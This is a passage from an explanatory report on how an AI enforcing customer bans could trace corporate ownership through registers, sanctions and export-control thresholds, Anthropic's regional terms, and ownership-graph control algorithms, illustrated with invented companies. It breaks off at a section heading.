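The test can also divide what most people would call one organization. An investment firm may manage dozens of funds, each with an LEI but no staff of its own. Foreign branches can also have LEIs, even though a branch is legally part of the company that opened it. An AI that counted each LEI as one organization would therefore treat a bank and its Paris branch as two.

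Other organizations have no entry in any company register. A ministry usually exists because of a law or a government decision, and the United Nations exists because of a treaty. Many countries let people form a trust or a partnership without registering it as a company. Some of these organizations can be identified by an LEI instead, since the ISO standard covers trusts, partnerships, public bodies and even sole traders. About 6,800 government entities and 84 international organizations had an LEI in June 2026.

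A tenants' campaign, a criminal gang or a group of volunteers who maintain a piece of software may have no identifier. An AI that relied on the registration test alone would find only individuals in these groups. It could ask each account owner for consent, but it would have nobody to ask on behalf of the campaign, and a ban on the gang would cover only the members listed by name.

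## Anonymous companies and registers of beneficial owners

An ownership test would group Fir with Alder, but only if somebody knew who the nominee on the register was acting for. The entry may be correct, because a nominee can legally own shares while somebody else takes the dividends and decides how to vote. Many governments have therefore told companies to report their beneficial owners, the human beings who ultimately own or control them.

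Fir may well be a shell company, a legal entity with no significant staff, assets or operations of its own. Shell companies often have lawful uses, such as holding a single building. According to *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022), anyone can buy a shell company online within hours or days for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, and it can open a bank account like any other company.

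### How owners hide

The simplest way to disguise who controls a shell company is to use a nominee, and Nielson and Sharman's *Signatures for Sale* describes how criminals abuse nominee services to do this. The nominees may know very little about it. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, describes the case of Lu Zhang, a nominee director for a New Zealand business called GT Group. A court convicted Zhang of 74 counts of giving a false address, then quickly let her go because she plainly knew of no other crime. GT Group had also formed shell companies that launderers used to move money for a Mexican drug cartel.

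Owners can also put several companies between themselves and the business, preferably in different countries. RUSI's *The Role of Beneficial Ownership Transparency in the Hard Power Era* (2026), a commentary from a British defence think tank, describes a case uncovered by journalists in which the Chinese agency that manages the country's foreign exchange reserves bought stakes in European gas, telecoms and wind-power businesses. It did so through seven shell companies in the British Virgin Islands, which controlled 28 holding companies in Luxembourg. An investigator needs a true answer at every link of such a chain. If the chance of getting one is 80% each time, the chance of reaching the end of a four-link chain is about 41%.

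In a trust, trustees hold property for the benefit of others, called beneficiaries. In Britain, a company must report a trustee who holds more than 25% of its shares. But the UK Government (2026) told a parliamentary committee that the company has to report a beneficiary only if that person has significant influence or control over the trust. Most British trusts also give their beneficiaries' names to the tax authority, which keeps them on a separate register that outsiders must apply to see.

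Finally, an owner can hold too small a share to be reportable. Companies House, the British registrar, calls a reportable owner a person with significant control, which includes anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes, according to its *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026). Four sisters with exactly 25% each would not meet that threshold, and five friends with 20% each would not meet even a threshold of "at least 25%".

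The British definition also covers people who can appoint directors or otherwise influence key decisions without formally owning anything. It therefore backs up a rule with a standard, much as Weisbach recommends for tax. The weakness is that the company itself applies the standard, and a company with something to hide will decide that nobody has such influence over it.

### An experiment in buying anonymity

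The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, relies heavily on corporate service providers, the businesses that form and sell companies. A provider is supposed to get certified proof of identity from each customer so that investigators can later trace the company to its owner. In 2010 and 2011, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether providers did this.

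The researchers posed as 21 fictitious consultants and emailed providers found through web searches. Each consultant wanted a company in order to limit liability, pay less tax and keep things confidential, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents the provider needed. If a provider didn't answer, the researchers sent a reminder after about a week, and if the answer didn't mention documents, they asked again. Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, count 7,456 emails to 3,771 providers in 180 countries. The 2022 paper reports 7,146 approaches.

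In about 48% of the replies, the provider did not ask for proper identification. In 22% the provider asked for none, and in about 26% the provider would accept an uncertified copy of a passport or something similar. These percentages count refusals as replies, which makes the providers look better than they were. Providers were willing to sell a company in roughly 2,030 replies, and in 616 of those (30%) they asked for no documents.

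The researchers also varied the customer's profile at random to see whether providers were more careful with risky customers. Outside the United States, 8.7% of approaches from a consultant in a rich country with little corruption led to an offer of a company with no identification required. The figure was 8.9% for a consultant who worked in government procurement in a corrupt country, and 5.4% for one who came from a country associated with terrorism and claimed to work for a charity in Saudi Arabia. Providers were somewhat more careful with this last customer, but 23 of them still offered an untraceable company. Reminding providers of the international rule had no significant effect.

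Anonymous companies were harder to get in tax havens than in rich countries. A customer had to approach more than 25 providers in offshore centres, on average, to get one offer without identification, but only about 10 in the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. American providers rarely replied, but more than 40% of those that did asked for no identification. Findley and colleagues think pressure from the large economies had led the offshore centres to reform, while the large economies were laxer about themselves. They also compared providers' behaviour with the strictness of each country's laws in 2010 and found what they call a relatively strong relationship. That description seems too strong, since the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation.

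The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. The share that produced an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that met the full standard fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, though refusals also rose. The researchers warn against reading much into the change because the two rounds used different pools of providers. Still, a decade of new rules had probably not made anonymous companies hard to buy. At 10% per approach, sending 22 emails would have given a buyer about a 90% chance of at least one such offer.

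These numbers call for caution because the researchers asked for terms but did not complete the purchases, so some providers might have demanded a passport before handing anything over. The second round is five years old, and several countries have changed their rules since. But a buyer trying to get around a ban needs only one careless provider, and can look for one in any country.

### Who can look up an owner today

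If sellers don't reliably check, a government can require the company to report its owners to a central register. Three large jurisdictions have moved in different directions on this.

The United States has mostly stopped requiring companies to report their beneficial owners. Its Corporate Transparency Act required millions of small companies to report them to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, but in March 2025 an interim rule limited the duty to foreign companies that had registered to do business in the country. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced on 11 August that the change was permanent and that FinCEN would delete the information it held on US persons. The rule took effect three days later, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US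 Persons* (Resnikoff, Barganz and colleagues, 2026). Foreign companies must still report, but only their foreign owners. The Treasury argues that the duty burdened law-abiding businesses and that ending it does not compromise national security. The public could never search this database, so the practical loss is small for most AI systems and larger for the police and banks.

A 2015 EU directive required member states to set up registers of beneficial owners, and a 2018 amendment gave the general public access to them. The EU's Court of Justice struck down that access in November 2022, and at least eight countries suspended public access straight after the judgment, according to Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026). A 2024 directive allows access to anyone who can show a "legitimate interest". Journalists, campaigners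 and academics who work on money laundering are presumed to have one, and so are people who may do business with the company concerned. That last group matters most here because it would include a business whose AI has just received an order from Fir.

Member states had until 10 July 2026 to put the detailed access rules into national law. On 25 September the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 of them that had not declared that they had done so, a year after it had sent similar notices to 11 states over an earlier deadline. Abbott Pugh (2026), in *Two months on*, checked what the 18 had done by 25 November:

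- Austria had new access rules in force.
- Greece had passed a law, but nobody could apply under it yet.
- Germany, Poland and the Netherlands had bills in parliament.
- Bulgaria had closed a consultation, and Estonia had announced a change of plan.
- Abbott Pugh found no new step in the other eleven.

A country can receive a notice even if it already gives some form of access to its register, as France and Luxembourg did. Even the Austrian system is slow by software standards. Officials have 12 working days to decide on an application, though their decision is valid across the EU.

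Britain has had a public register since 2016. The Crown Dependencies (Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man) promised in 2019 to follow but paused the plan because of the EU case. Transparency International UK's *Opening Up Offshore Secrecy II* (2026) found that none of them had introduced even legitimate-interest access by the EU's July deadline, and that it was still not in force in November. Their proposals would admit journalists and campaigners working to prevent money laundering, along with digital businesses that check customers for others, but not an ordinary supplier. Those admitted would not see past owners or the date anyone became an owner, so they couldn't tell whether Alder had sold Fir a day before the ban or a day after.

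Some of Britain's Overseas Territories have registers that are called open but give the public little access. When TaxWatch tried to use them for *The transparency registers that weren't*, it found that one of five registers that ministers had praised did not exist. For others, applicants had to provide documents linking a company to money laundering or terrorist financing before they could learn who owned it, though finding such a link is often why they apply.

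### The case for keeping owners private

The Court of Justice closed the registers because they let a potentially unlimited number of people learn about an owner's finances. It held that this interfered with the rights to private life and to the protection of personal data, whatever anyone then did with the information. One of the people who brought the case feared being kidnapped, since criminals could use the register to find out who was rich and where they lived.

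Transparency International EU considers that fear overstated. It argues that the registers don't list anyone's net worth, that owners can usually give a work address, that companies rely on systems the state provides, and that there is no evidence that disclosure causes harm. The point about evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a victim would rarely know where a criminal had found the address. And although the registers don't list net worth, a name on the register combined with the company's published accounts can give a fair idea of it. An AI could do this for every owner in a country within a day or so.

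The UK Government believes that a public register can be compatible with the right to privacy. Since 2022, offshore companies that own British property have had to name their owners in one. Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi found in *The End of Londongrad?* that purchases by companies from tax havens then fell relative to purchases by other foreign companies. This suggests that some buyers cared a good deal about staying hidden, though they may have had lawful reasons.

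To apply an exclusion constraint, an AI needs to know whether a barred company or person is behind the customer. A register could show this as a yes or a no, so the AI may not need the owner's name. The Crown Dependencies all already check the people and companies on their registers against sanctions lists, but they don't show users the result. Publishing it would reveal very little about anyone who is not on a list. However, it would work only for lists that the registrar checks, so it wouldn't help an AI enforce a private ban on Alder.

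### Britain's identity checks

Public access to a register does little good if its entries are false. For years nobody verified the information that companies submitted to the British register. Its listed owners included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX. Transparency International UK also cites research that found 65,000 firms had named an offshore company as their controlling "person", which the law forbids in most cases.

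On 18 November 2025, Britain began to require directors and beneficial owners to prove their identity, either online with the government or through an authorised agent, such as an accountant. New directors have to do this before they take up the post. Companies confirm their details each year in a filing called a confirmation statement. Existing directors had to verify their identity with the first statement due after the start date, and owners who were also directors had another 14 days.

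*Enforcement and Evasion in Beneficial Ownership Registers* (Bomare, Collin and Nappert, 2026) measures how people responded when the requirement became binding. Companies file at different times of the year, so the requirement reached some people months before others. If verification jumps among people whose deadline has just arrived but not among those still waiting, the deadline is the likely cause.

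They found that verification rose by 46.2 percentage points among beneficial owners who were also directors. For example, if 30% of these people would have verified without the requirement, about 76% did so with it. The estimates for directors run from 12.8 to 53.0 points, too wide a range for a single figure, but even the low end is substantial.

The study also found that some companies avoided the requirement by filing early. A company whose statement was due in December 2025 could file it in early November, before the requirement began, and not owe another for a year. Companies became 5.4 to 12.6 percentage points more likely to use this loophole. Bomare, Collin and Nappert want Companies House to treat such early filing as a sign of risk. It can only be a weak sign, since some of those companies surely filed early because they had a well-organized accountant or wanted to put off the paperwork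 for a year. The deferral has also run out by now, so early filing shows only that a company once delayed, not that it is still unverified.

A more lasting problem is the agents who verify other people's identities. Bomare, Collin and Nappert gave each agent a risk score and found that the riskiest tenth handled 40.7% of all delegated checks on beneficial owners based abroad. If risky agents were no busier than the rest, their share would be about 10%. A high score doesn't prove that an agent did a bad check, but British police would find foreign owners the hardest to trace. ICAEW, an accountants' professional body, tells its members to ask why a client has come to them, since most people can easily verify their own identity.

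By November 2026 about 90% of live companies had complied, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026), and the checks had led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data. To get companies to comply, Companies House sent 983,000 warning letters in roughly the first six months, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026), which cites a freedom of information request. The register holds about 5.5 million companies, so the remaining 10% would be roughly half a million. Companies House plans to mark unverified people on the public register, which an AI could read for free.

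Verification establishes that the person on the record exists and is who they claim to be, but not that they own the company. It would stop a filing in the name of Mr Jesus Christ, but Fir's nominee could pass with an ordinary passport. Tax Policy Associates, a British think tank, expected fraudsters to respond to the checks by using foreign directors whom the authorities couldn't trace, or British people hired on Facebook for a small fee.

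### What an AI could learn about Fir

Suppose the ban on Alder is in force and an order arrives from Fir. What the AI can look up depends mostly on where Fir is registered. If Fir is British, the AI can read the nominee's name within seconds and may soon be able to see whether the nominee has verified it. If Fir is Austrian, the business that runs the AI can apply and wait up to 12 working days. If Fir is from Jersey, an ordinary business can't get access yet, and if Fir is American, FinCEN has no record to look up.

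Even an honest entry for Fir might not mention Alder, because a beneficial owner is a human being. If one woman owned all of Alder, Fir's entry might name her, and the AI would have to notice that Alder's entry named her too. If thousands of small shareholders owned Alder, there might be nobody above the reporting threshold.

Other people know more about Fir's ownership than the register shows. The provider that formed Fir may have a copy of somebody's passport, although the experiments suggest that it may never have asked for one. Fir's bank should have made its own enquiries, because British law doesn't let regulated firms rely on the register alone to identify a customer's owners, as ICAS's *Reliance on Companies House verification for AML Customer Due Diligence* explains to accountants. Neither the provider nor the bank is likely to show its files to a supplier's AI, though. The nominee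 and Alder's managers know the full arrangement, but they have the most reason to hide it.

The AI's remaining option is to require Fir to provide a signed statement of who owns the company and on whose behalf, with supporting documents. A liar may sign anyway, but a false statement would give the supplier grounds to cancel the contract later, and a nominee who took a small fee for the use of their name may not want to sign a specific lie.

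The register is more useful for deciding which customers to question. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 new customers are fronts for barred companies, and that one pattern, such as an owner who appears at hundreds of unrelated companies, shows up for 30% of the fronts and 1% of the honest customers. The AI would flag 60 fronts and 98 honest customers, so a flagged customer would have a 38% chance of being a front. That is enough to justify some questions but hardly enough to justify a refusal. Among the customers without a flag, the share of fronts would fall only from 2% to 1.4%, so the AI would learn very little from a clean entry.

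Under a protective constraint, the secrecy works against Alder. If one of Alder's managers tells an AI that it may enter Fir's systems, the AI has no evidence that Alder has authority over Fir and should ask Fir's registered officers. Alder could prove its authority only by showing its agreement with the nominee, but that agreement would also bring Fir under the ban.

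## Ownership thresholds in export controls and AI companies' terms

Sometimes an AI learns who owns a customer from an accurate register or the customer's honest answer. It then needs to know how large an ownership stake must be to matter. A ban that only names companies avoids that question but is easy to evade, so American regulators have begun to consider ownership stakes as well as names, and Anthropic does something similar in its terms for using Claude.

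### The Treasury's 50 percent rule

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, or OFAC, publishes a list of people and companies under American sanctions. Americans generally may not do business with the listed parties and must freeze any of those parties' property that they hold. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, the same restrictions generally apply to any company in which sanctioned parties own at least 50%, even if the company itself isn't listed. Indirect holdings count, and holdings are added together, so the rule covers a company if two sanctioned people each own 25% of it.

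This saves OFAC from finding and listing every subsidiary, but it passes much of the work to sellers. In Kaplow's terms, the 50 percent rule takes very little work to write but a good deal to apply. With a plain list, a seller only has to look for the customer's name. Under the rule, the seller also has to find the customer's owners, then the owners of any companies among them, and check all of those names against the list.

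### The Affiliates Rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a separate list, the Entity List, of foreign companies and other bodies that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them many American goods and technologies. Until September 2025, a listing covered a company's branches but not its subsidiaries, unless BIS listed those too. BIS called this the "legally distinct" standard.

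That was close to the registration test, but narrower in one respect. Most listings applied only in the country BIS named. A Chinese company's listing, for example, usually did not cover its sales office in Malaysia, even though the office was legally part of the company.

*Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (Federal Register, 2025), usually called the Affiliates Rule, took effect on 29 September 2025. It automatically extended the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company in which they owned at least 50%, directly or indirectly. It did the same for companies owned by parties on a list of military customers and by some of the parties on OFAC's list. One reason BIS gave for the rule was that listed companies could create new companies, which BIS would then have to find and add to the list by publishing another rule. Jeffrey Kessler,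 the head of BIS, said in a statement reported by Kharon, a company that sells screening data, that BIS was "closing the loopholes".

BIS illustrates the rule with two listed companies, A and B, which own 35% and 15% of Company C. Their stakes add up to 50%, so the restrictions apply to C, whether or not A and B have ever cooperated. C is also subject to the stricter of its owners' licence conditions, even if the owner with those conditions holds only the 15% stake.

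The rule doesn't apply to American companies, even those that a listed company owns outright. BIS can also exempt an affiliate that poses no significant risk of passing goods to its listed owner. A company like Cedar can ask for this exemption, but it would have nowhere to appeal if a supplier's AI turned it away.

### What to do when the share is unknown

The arithmetic requires ownership percentages, which are often missing, including from most of the links in GLEIF's data. BIS dealt with this by adding a "red flag" to its guidance. An exporter that knows a listed company owns some of a customer must find out how much. If it can't, it must apply for a licence before shipping, unless one of a few exceptions applies.

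An AI could follow the same procedure by choosing among three answers instead of two: below the threshold, at or above it, or unknown. If the answer was unknown, the AI would send the order to a person. Without that option, it would have to treat a missing ownership figure as either zero or 100%, and both would often be wrong.

BIS also treats a significant minority stake or a shared director as a warning sign. Such links don't trigger the restrictions, but the exporter should enquire further. If Alder were on the Entity List, its 30% stake in Dogwood would be a warning sign of this kind.

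The duty to establish a percentage is harder on an honest customer than on one that hides its owners well. If Dogwood admits that Alder is a shareholder but has no current figure, the exporter has to stop and investigate. If Fir names only its nominee, the exporter may have no reason to suspect a listed owner. A separate prohibition covers some of these cases. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, a law firm's summary, it applies when the exporter has reason to know that a company is acting as a front for a listed one, whether or not the two are affiliates.

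Under the Affiliates Rule, an exporter is liable even if it did not know who owned the customer, although its knowledge affects the size of the penalty. An exporter's AI could search every available record, reach the most reasonable conclusion and still cause the exporter to break the rule. This gives exporters a strong reason to prefer an AI that refuses too many customers, because they lose only one sale when it wrongly refuses a customer, even though the customer loses a supplier.

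### How far the rule reached, and its suspension

When BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, it expected to receive 245 fewer licence applications, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2025). That number is a poor guide to how many companies the rule covered. An exporter applies for a licence only if it still hopes to make a sale, and many would rather drop the customer. One listed group can also have hundreds of subsidiaries that never try to buy anything American.

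The rule was in force for six weeks. The White House announced its suspension on 1 November 2025, after trade talks with China, and the suspension began on 10 November, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025). The rule was due to return automatically a year later, but days before that, BIS issued *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), which continues the suspension until 10 January 2027.

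So in December 2026 the older standard applies again, and a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List is not covered by its parent's listing merely because of that ownership. The Treasury's 50 percent rule for its own sanctions remains in force. An AI that learned about the Affiliates Rule from articles written in October 2025 might refuse customers whom its operator may lawfully serve. If the rule returns in January, an AI with newer information could make the opposite mistake. The AI therefore has to check whether the threshold applies on the day of the order.

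### Working out Cedar

Suppose that BIS lists Alder and that the Affiliates Rule is back in force. Alder owns 60% of Birch, and Birch owns exactly 50% of Cedar. The restrictions pass down the chain one link at a time:

1. Alder is on the list and owns at least 50% of Birch, so the restrictions reach Birch.
2. Birch is now under the restrictions and owns at least 50% of Cedar, so they reach Cedar too.

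BIS's own example includes the same step. The listed companies own 50% of Company C, which owns 50% of Company D. The restrictions apply to D even though the listed companies' indirect share of it is only 25%.

The alternative is to multiply the shares along the chain:

0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30

On this calculation Alder owns 30% of Cedar, well below the threshold.

Multiplying the stakes measures Alder's share of the money Cedar pays out. If Cedar pays a dividend of $100, Birch receives $50, and if Birch passes it all on, Alder gets $30 and Birch's other shareholders get $20. But Birch casts all its votes in Cedar as a block, and Alder can normally use its majority in Birch to decide how. Passing the restrictions down the chain reflects that influence, so it suits BIS's purpose better, because BIS worries that goods sold to an affiliate will end up with the listed company.

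The difference grows with the length of the chain. If a listed company owns 51% of a second company, which owns 51% of a third, and so on for four links, multiplying the percentages gives the listed company about 6.8% of the last one, even though each company owns a majority of the next.

Passing restrictions down the chain can also miss companies that multiplication would include. Suppose Alder owned 40% of a new company directly, and a holding company in which Alder had 40% owned another 50%. Multiplication gives Alder a total of 40% + 20% = 60%. But Alder's stake in the holding company is too small for the restrictions to cover the holding company, so only Alder's direct 40% counts. An AI could run both calculations and ask questions when the results differ, although larger ownership networks need an algorithm.

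The exact wording of the threshold also matters, because businesses often split joint ventures equally. If the rule said "more than 50%" instead of "at least 50%", the second step would fail and Cedar would be free of the restrictions. Half the votes usually lets an owner block a decision but not force one through. A threshold of "at least 50%" treats the power to block decisions as control, and the resulting restrictions also burden the owner of the other half.

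BIS made some allowance for this with a temporary licence. For about the first two months, it was to let exporters keep dealing, in most countries, with joint ventures whose other partner came from the United States or one of a group of mostly friendly countries. But BIS also asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower, and a 25% threshold would cover Dogwood.

The same threshold would be a poor test of consent because it would let Alder consent on Cedar's behalf, even though the owner of Cedar's other half has as many votes as Birch.

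### Anthropic's terms

Some AI companies refuse service to whole countries. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China or certain other regions, but *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that companies from these regions were still getting access, for example through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic therefore barred organizations whose ownership structures subject them to control from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. These include organizations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

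Anthropic's main reason is that authoritarian governments can compel companies to share data or work with intelligence services, and a subsidiary abroad can't easily resist. It also fears that such companies will use Claude to improve their own models through distillation (training one model on another's output) and then compete with American companies. This concern is partly commercial, though Anthropic also presents it as a security concern.

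Unlike BIS, Anthropic combines a standard with a number. The standard is control from an unsupported region, and majority ownership is one way to meet it. Suppose Alder, headquartered in an unsupported region, owns 60% of Birch, and Birch owns 50% of Cedar. Birch and Cedar are both based in Singapore. Birch is clearly barred because Alder owns more than half of it. Cedar does not meet the ownership test, which requires more than 50%, because Birch's direct stake is exactly 50% and multiplying the stakes gives Alder only 30%. Anthropic could still bar Cedar under the standard if it decided that half the votes put Cedar under Alder's control.

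Dogwood raises the same question with a 30% stake. The terms probably don't cover Elm, because Alder owns none of it. Yet Elm could give Alder everything Claude produced for it, and Alder's government could demand that output just as easily. The terms do bar a Singapore bakery with a Chinese majority owner, though the bakery seems unlikely to pose much of a threat.

The terms forbid the use of overseas subsidiaries, but a company that hides its owners can still open an account. Anthropic then needs the same evidence about Fir that any other supplier would need. Claude usually has access only to a conversation, so Anthropic has to do most of the checking when an account is opened or when it reviews its customers.

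### The Singapore subsidiaries

Other developers have drawn the boundary differently. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times investigation in which OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supply advanced AI to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sales are legal, even though all three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list, which names companies that the US government accuses of ties to the Chinese military.

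The Affiliates Rule would not obviously change that. It does not extend the 1260H list. It also restricts exports, and BIS has long held that no export takes place when a foreign customer uses software on an American server without downloading it, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The supplier's terms can therefore matter more than export law for access to an AI model.

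The parents presumably own most of their Singapore subsidiaries, in which case Anthropic's terms would bar all three. Under the registration test, the subsidiaries are Singapore companies, separate from their parents. One AI developer can therefore bar a customer because of its place in a corporate group while another accepts it, and an AI asked to "follow the rules on Chinese companies" could not tell which boundary was meant.

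### The headquarters of the ultimate parent

Renting computing power was a similar loophole. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity over the cloud was not subject to its export rules. A Chinese company that needed a licence to buy advanced chips could therefore use the same chips in a data centre in another country. BIS changed this in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), presents the change as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

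An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to a company with its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same rule applies if the company's ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places. Recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies are exempt.

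Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's summary, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already provide this much to the companies concerned have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

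BIS had used the ultimate-parent test before. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) explains that the test has applied to exports of advanced chips since November 2023, including chips for subsidiaries in other countries. A January 2026 BIS rule also required applicants for some chip licences to list remote users whose ultimate parent was in China or one of seven other places.

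To apply the test, an AI would find the company at the top of the customer's group and where that company has its headquarters. It doesn't need a list of barred companies, and it may not need the exact ownership percentage at every link in the chain. Registering another subsidiary doesn't change the result, because the new company has the same ultimate parent.

The AI needs to know what counts as a parent and a headquarters. A parent could be the majority shareholder, the company that consolidates the accounts, as in GLEIF's data, or whoever chooses the board. A headquarters could be the registered office or the place where the senior managers work. A group whose top company is registered in the Cayman Islands but run from Beijing is headquartered in China only under the second definition. An AI should therefore record both addresses and, if they conflict, leave the decision to someone who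 knows which definition applies. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats it as a red flag when a seller can't find out where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

This test can also miss owners that a 50% threshold would catch. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each own 20% of a Singapore business. Their stakes total 60%, but none of them has to be its parent. BIS partly covers this by telling data centres and chip exporters to investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the countries concerned, but such a stake doesn't by itself make its holder the ultimate parent.

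Belonging to a larger group helps some companies. The same rule introduces a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but waives it for companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent, provided the exporter reports the sales. A Malaysian subsidiary of an American company will therefore want to show that it belongs to its parent, while a subsidiary of a Chinese company may want to look independent. An AI should be as willing to doubt a company's claim that it belongs to a group as its claim that it is independent.

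The rules also need to define where a data centre begins and ends, because otherwise an operator could stay below the threshold by dividing its chips among several buildings. BIS counts linked data centres together when they share resources and work as a unified whole, which is much closer to an integration test. Morrison Foerster already advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

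If Alder has its headquarters in China, the ultimate-parent test clearly covers Birch in Singapore. Whether it covers Cedar depends on who owns the other half. If 50 small investors own 1% each, Birch will probably control Cedar, and Alder looks like the ultimate parent. If a single American company owns that half, Cedar has two equally plausible parents, and the percentages alone don't show which one is in charge.

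## Computing control and finding hidden links in ownership graphs

Cedar's position depends on who owns its other half, so an AI has to examine the whole pattern of shareholdings rather than one percentage. Programs that do this treat ownership as a graph in which each company or person is a point and an arrow runs from each owner to each company in which it holds shares. The arrow's weight is the size of the holding. In the invented example, arrows run from Alder to Birch (60%), from Birch to Cedar (50%) and from Alder to Dogwood (30%). No arrow runs from Alder to Elm, and Fir's only arrow comes from its nominee.

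### Adding up every path

Multiplying the stakes along the chain gave Alder 30% of Cedar. Integrated ownership does the same for a whole graph, by multiplying the weights along every path from an owner to a company and adding up the results. Let W be a table, or matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of company j that i owns directly. Then W² gives the shares that owners hold through one company in between, W³ through two, and so on. The total is

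W + W² + W³ + … = W(I − W)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Glattfelder and Battiston (2009), in *Backbone of complex networks of corporations*, used this formula to study the stock markets of 48 countries. It works as long as no group of companies entirely owns itself.

The formula gives strange results when companies own one another. Suppose Gorse owns all of Hazel, Hazel owns 90% of Gorse, and Alder owns the other 10% of Gorse. A path from Gorse to Hazel can go round this loop any number of times, so Gorse's integrated ownership of Hazel is

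1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

or 1,000%. Alder's is 100% of both companies. That is correct for dividends, because Alder is the only owner outside the loop and all the money that leaves it goes to Alder. It is badly wrong for control. Alder has a tenth of the votes at Gorse, and the directors of Gorse and Hazel can use the other shares to keep each other in office.

In *The network of global corporate control*, Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011) correct both errors. To work out what Gorse controls, they delete the arrows that point back to it, which leaves Gorse with 100% of Hazel. They also stop value from going round the loop repeatedly before it reaches an outside owner, so Alder gets a tenth of the combined value of Gorse and Hazel instead of all of it. In their own example, six companies are worth one unit each, yet the uncorrected formula gives one of them control over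 54 units. The correction reduces this to about 3.7.

### The control algorithm

Multiplication suits dividends better than control. Bellomarini, Benedetti and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 and Company Knowledge Graphs*, use a definition without any multiplication. X controls Y if X and the companies it already controls hold more than half of Y's votes between them. A program can apply this in four steps:

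1. Start a group that contains only X.
2. For each company outside the group, add up the votes that members of the group hold.
3. Bring in every company where the total is more than half.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no company joins.

The process always ends, because the group only grows and the number of companies is finite. Ownership loops don't cause problems, because a company can join only once.

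The algorithm starts from Alder and adds Birch in the first round. It adds nothing in the second round, because Birch's 50% of Cedar is not more than half and Alder's 30% of Dogwood is still too little, so it stops with Alder and Birch. If step 3 required "at least half", Cedar would join too. With that wording, and with all the listed companies in the starting group, the algorithm would closely follow the Affiliates Rule.

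Bellomarini and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Bank of Italy, wanted to help the Italian government use its "golden power" to veto foreign takeovers of strategic companies. In one of their examples, a foreign company buys 51% of a firm that owns 20% of a strategic company, then buys 90% of another firm that owns 31% of it. The buyer now controls both firms, and their combined 51% stake gives it control of the strategic company. Multiplying the percentages along each ownership path and adding the results would give the buyer only 38%. Neither purchase alone gives it control, so the government would have to block whichever came second.

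They also describe two stricter checks. One treats all the suspected buyers as if they controlled one another, in case they are secretly working together. The other assumes that the suspect owns every share whose owner is unknown. If nobody knew who owned the other half of Cedar, the ordinary check would leave Cedar out and this stricter one would include it. An AI that got these two different results would have a reason to ask about Cedar.

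The cautious check would often produce false alarms. In a register that lists only owners with more than 25%, all 70 of Dogwood's small shareholders would be missing, and the check would treat Dogwood as controlled by Alder. It would also miss Fir, because the nominee is listed as an owner, leaving no unknown owner to raise suspicion.

The Italian graph was built from 2018 company data and had almost 7 million points, about two thirds of them people. The program took about two hours to divide it into groups. It put two companies in the same group if one had more than 50% integrated ownership of the other, or if a third party had that much of both. It found 283,281 groups with an average of 2.8 companies, though the largest had 21,436. The third party could be a person, so a bakery and a garage with the same majority owner would form one group. Such a group might suit a ban on the owner, but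 it would be a poor reason to let the bakery consent to a search of the garage's files. Bellomarini and colleagues presented the takeover checks as work in progress and gave worked examples but no error rates.

### Alder's power in Dogwood

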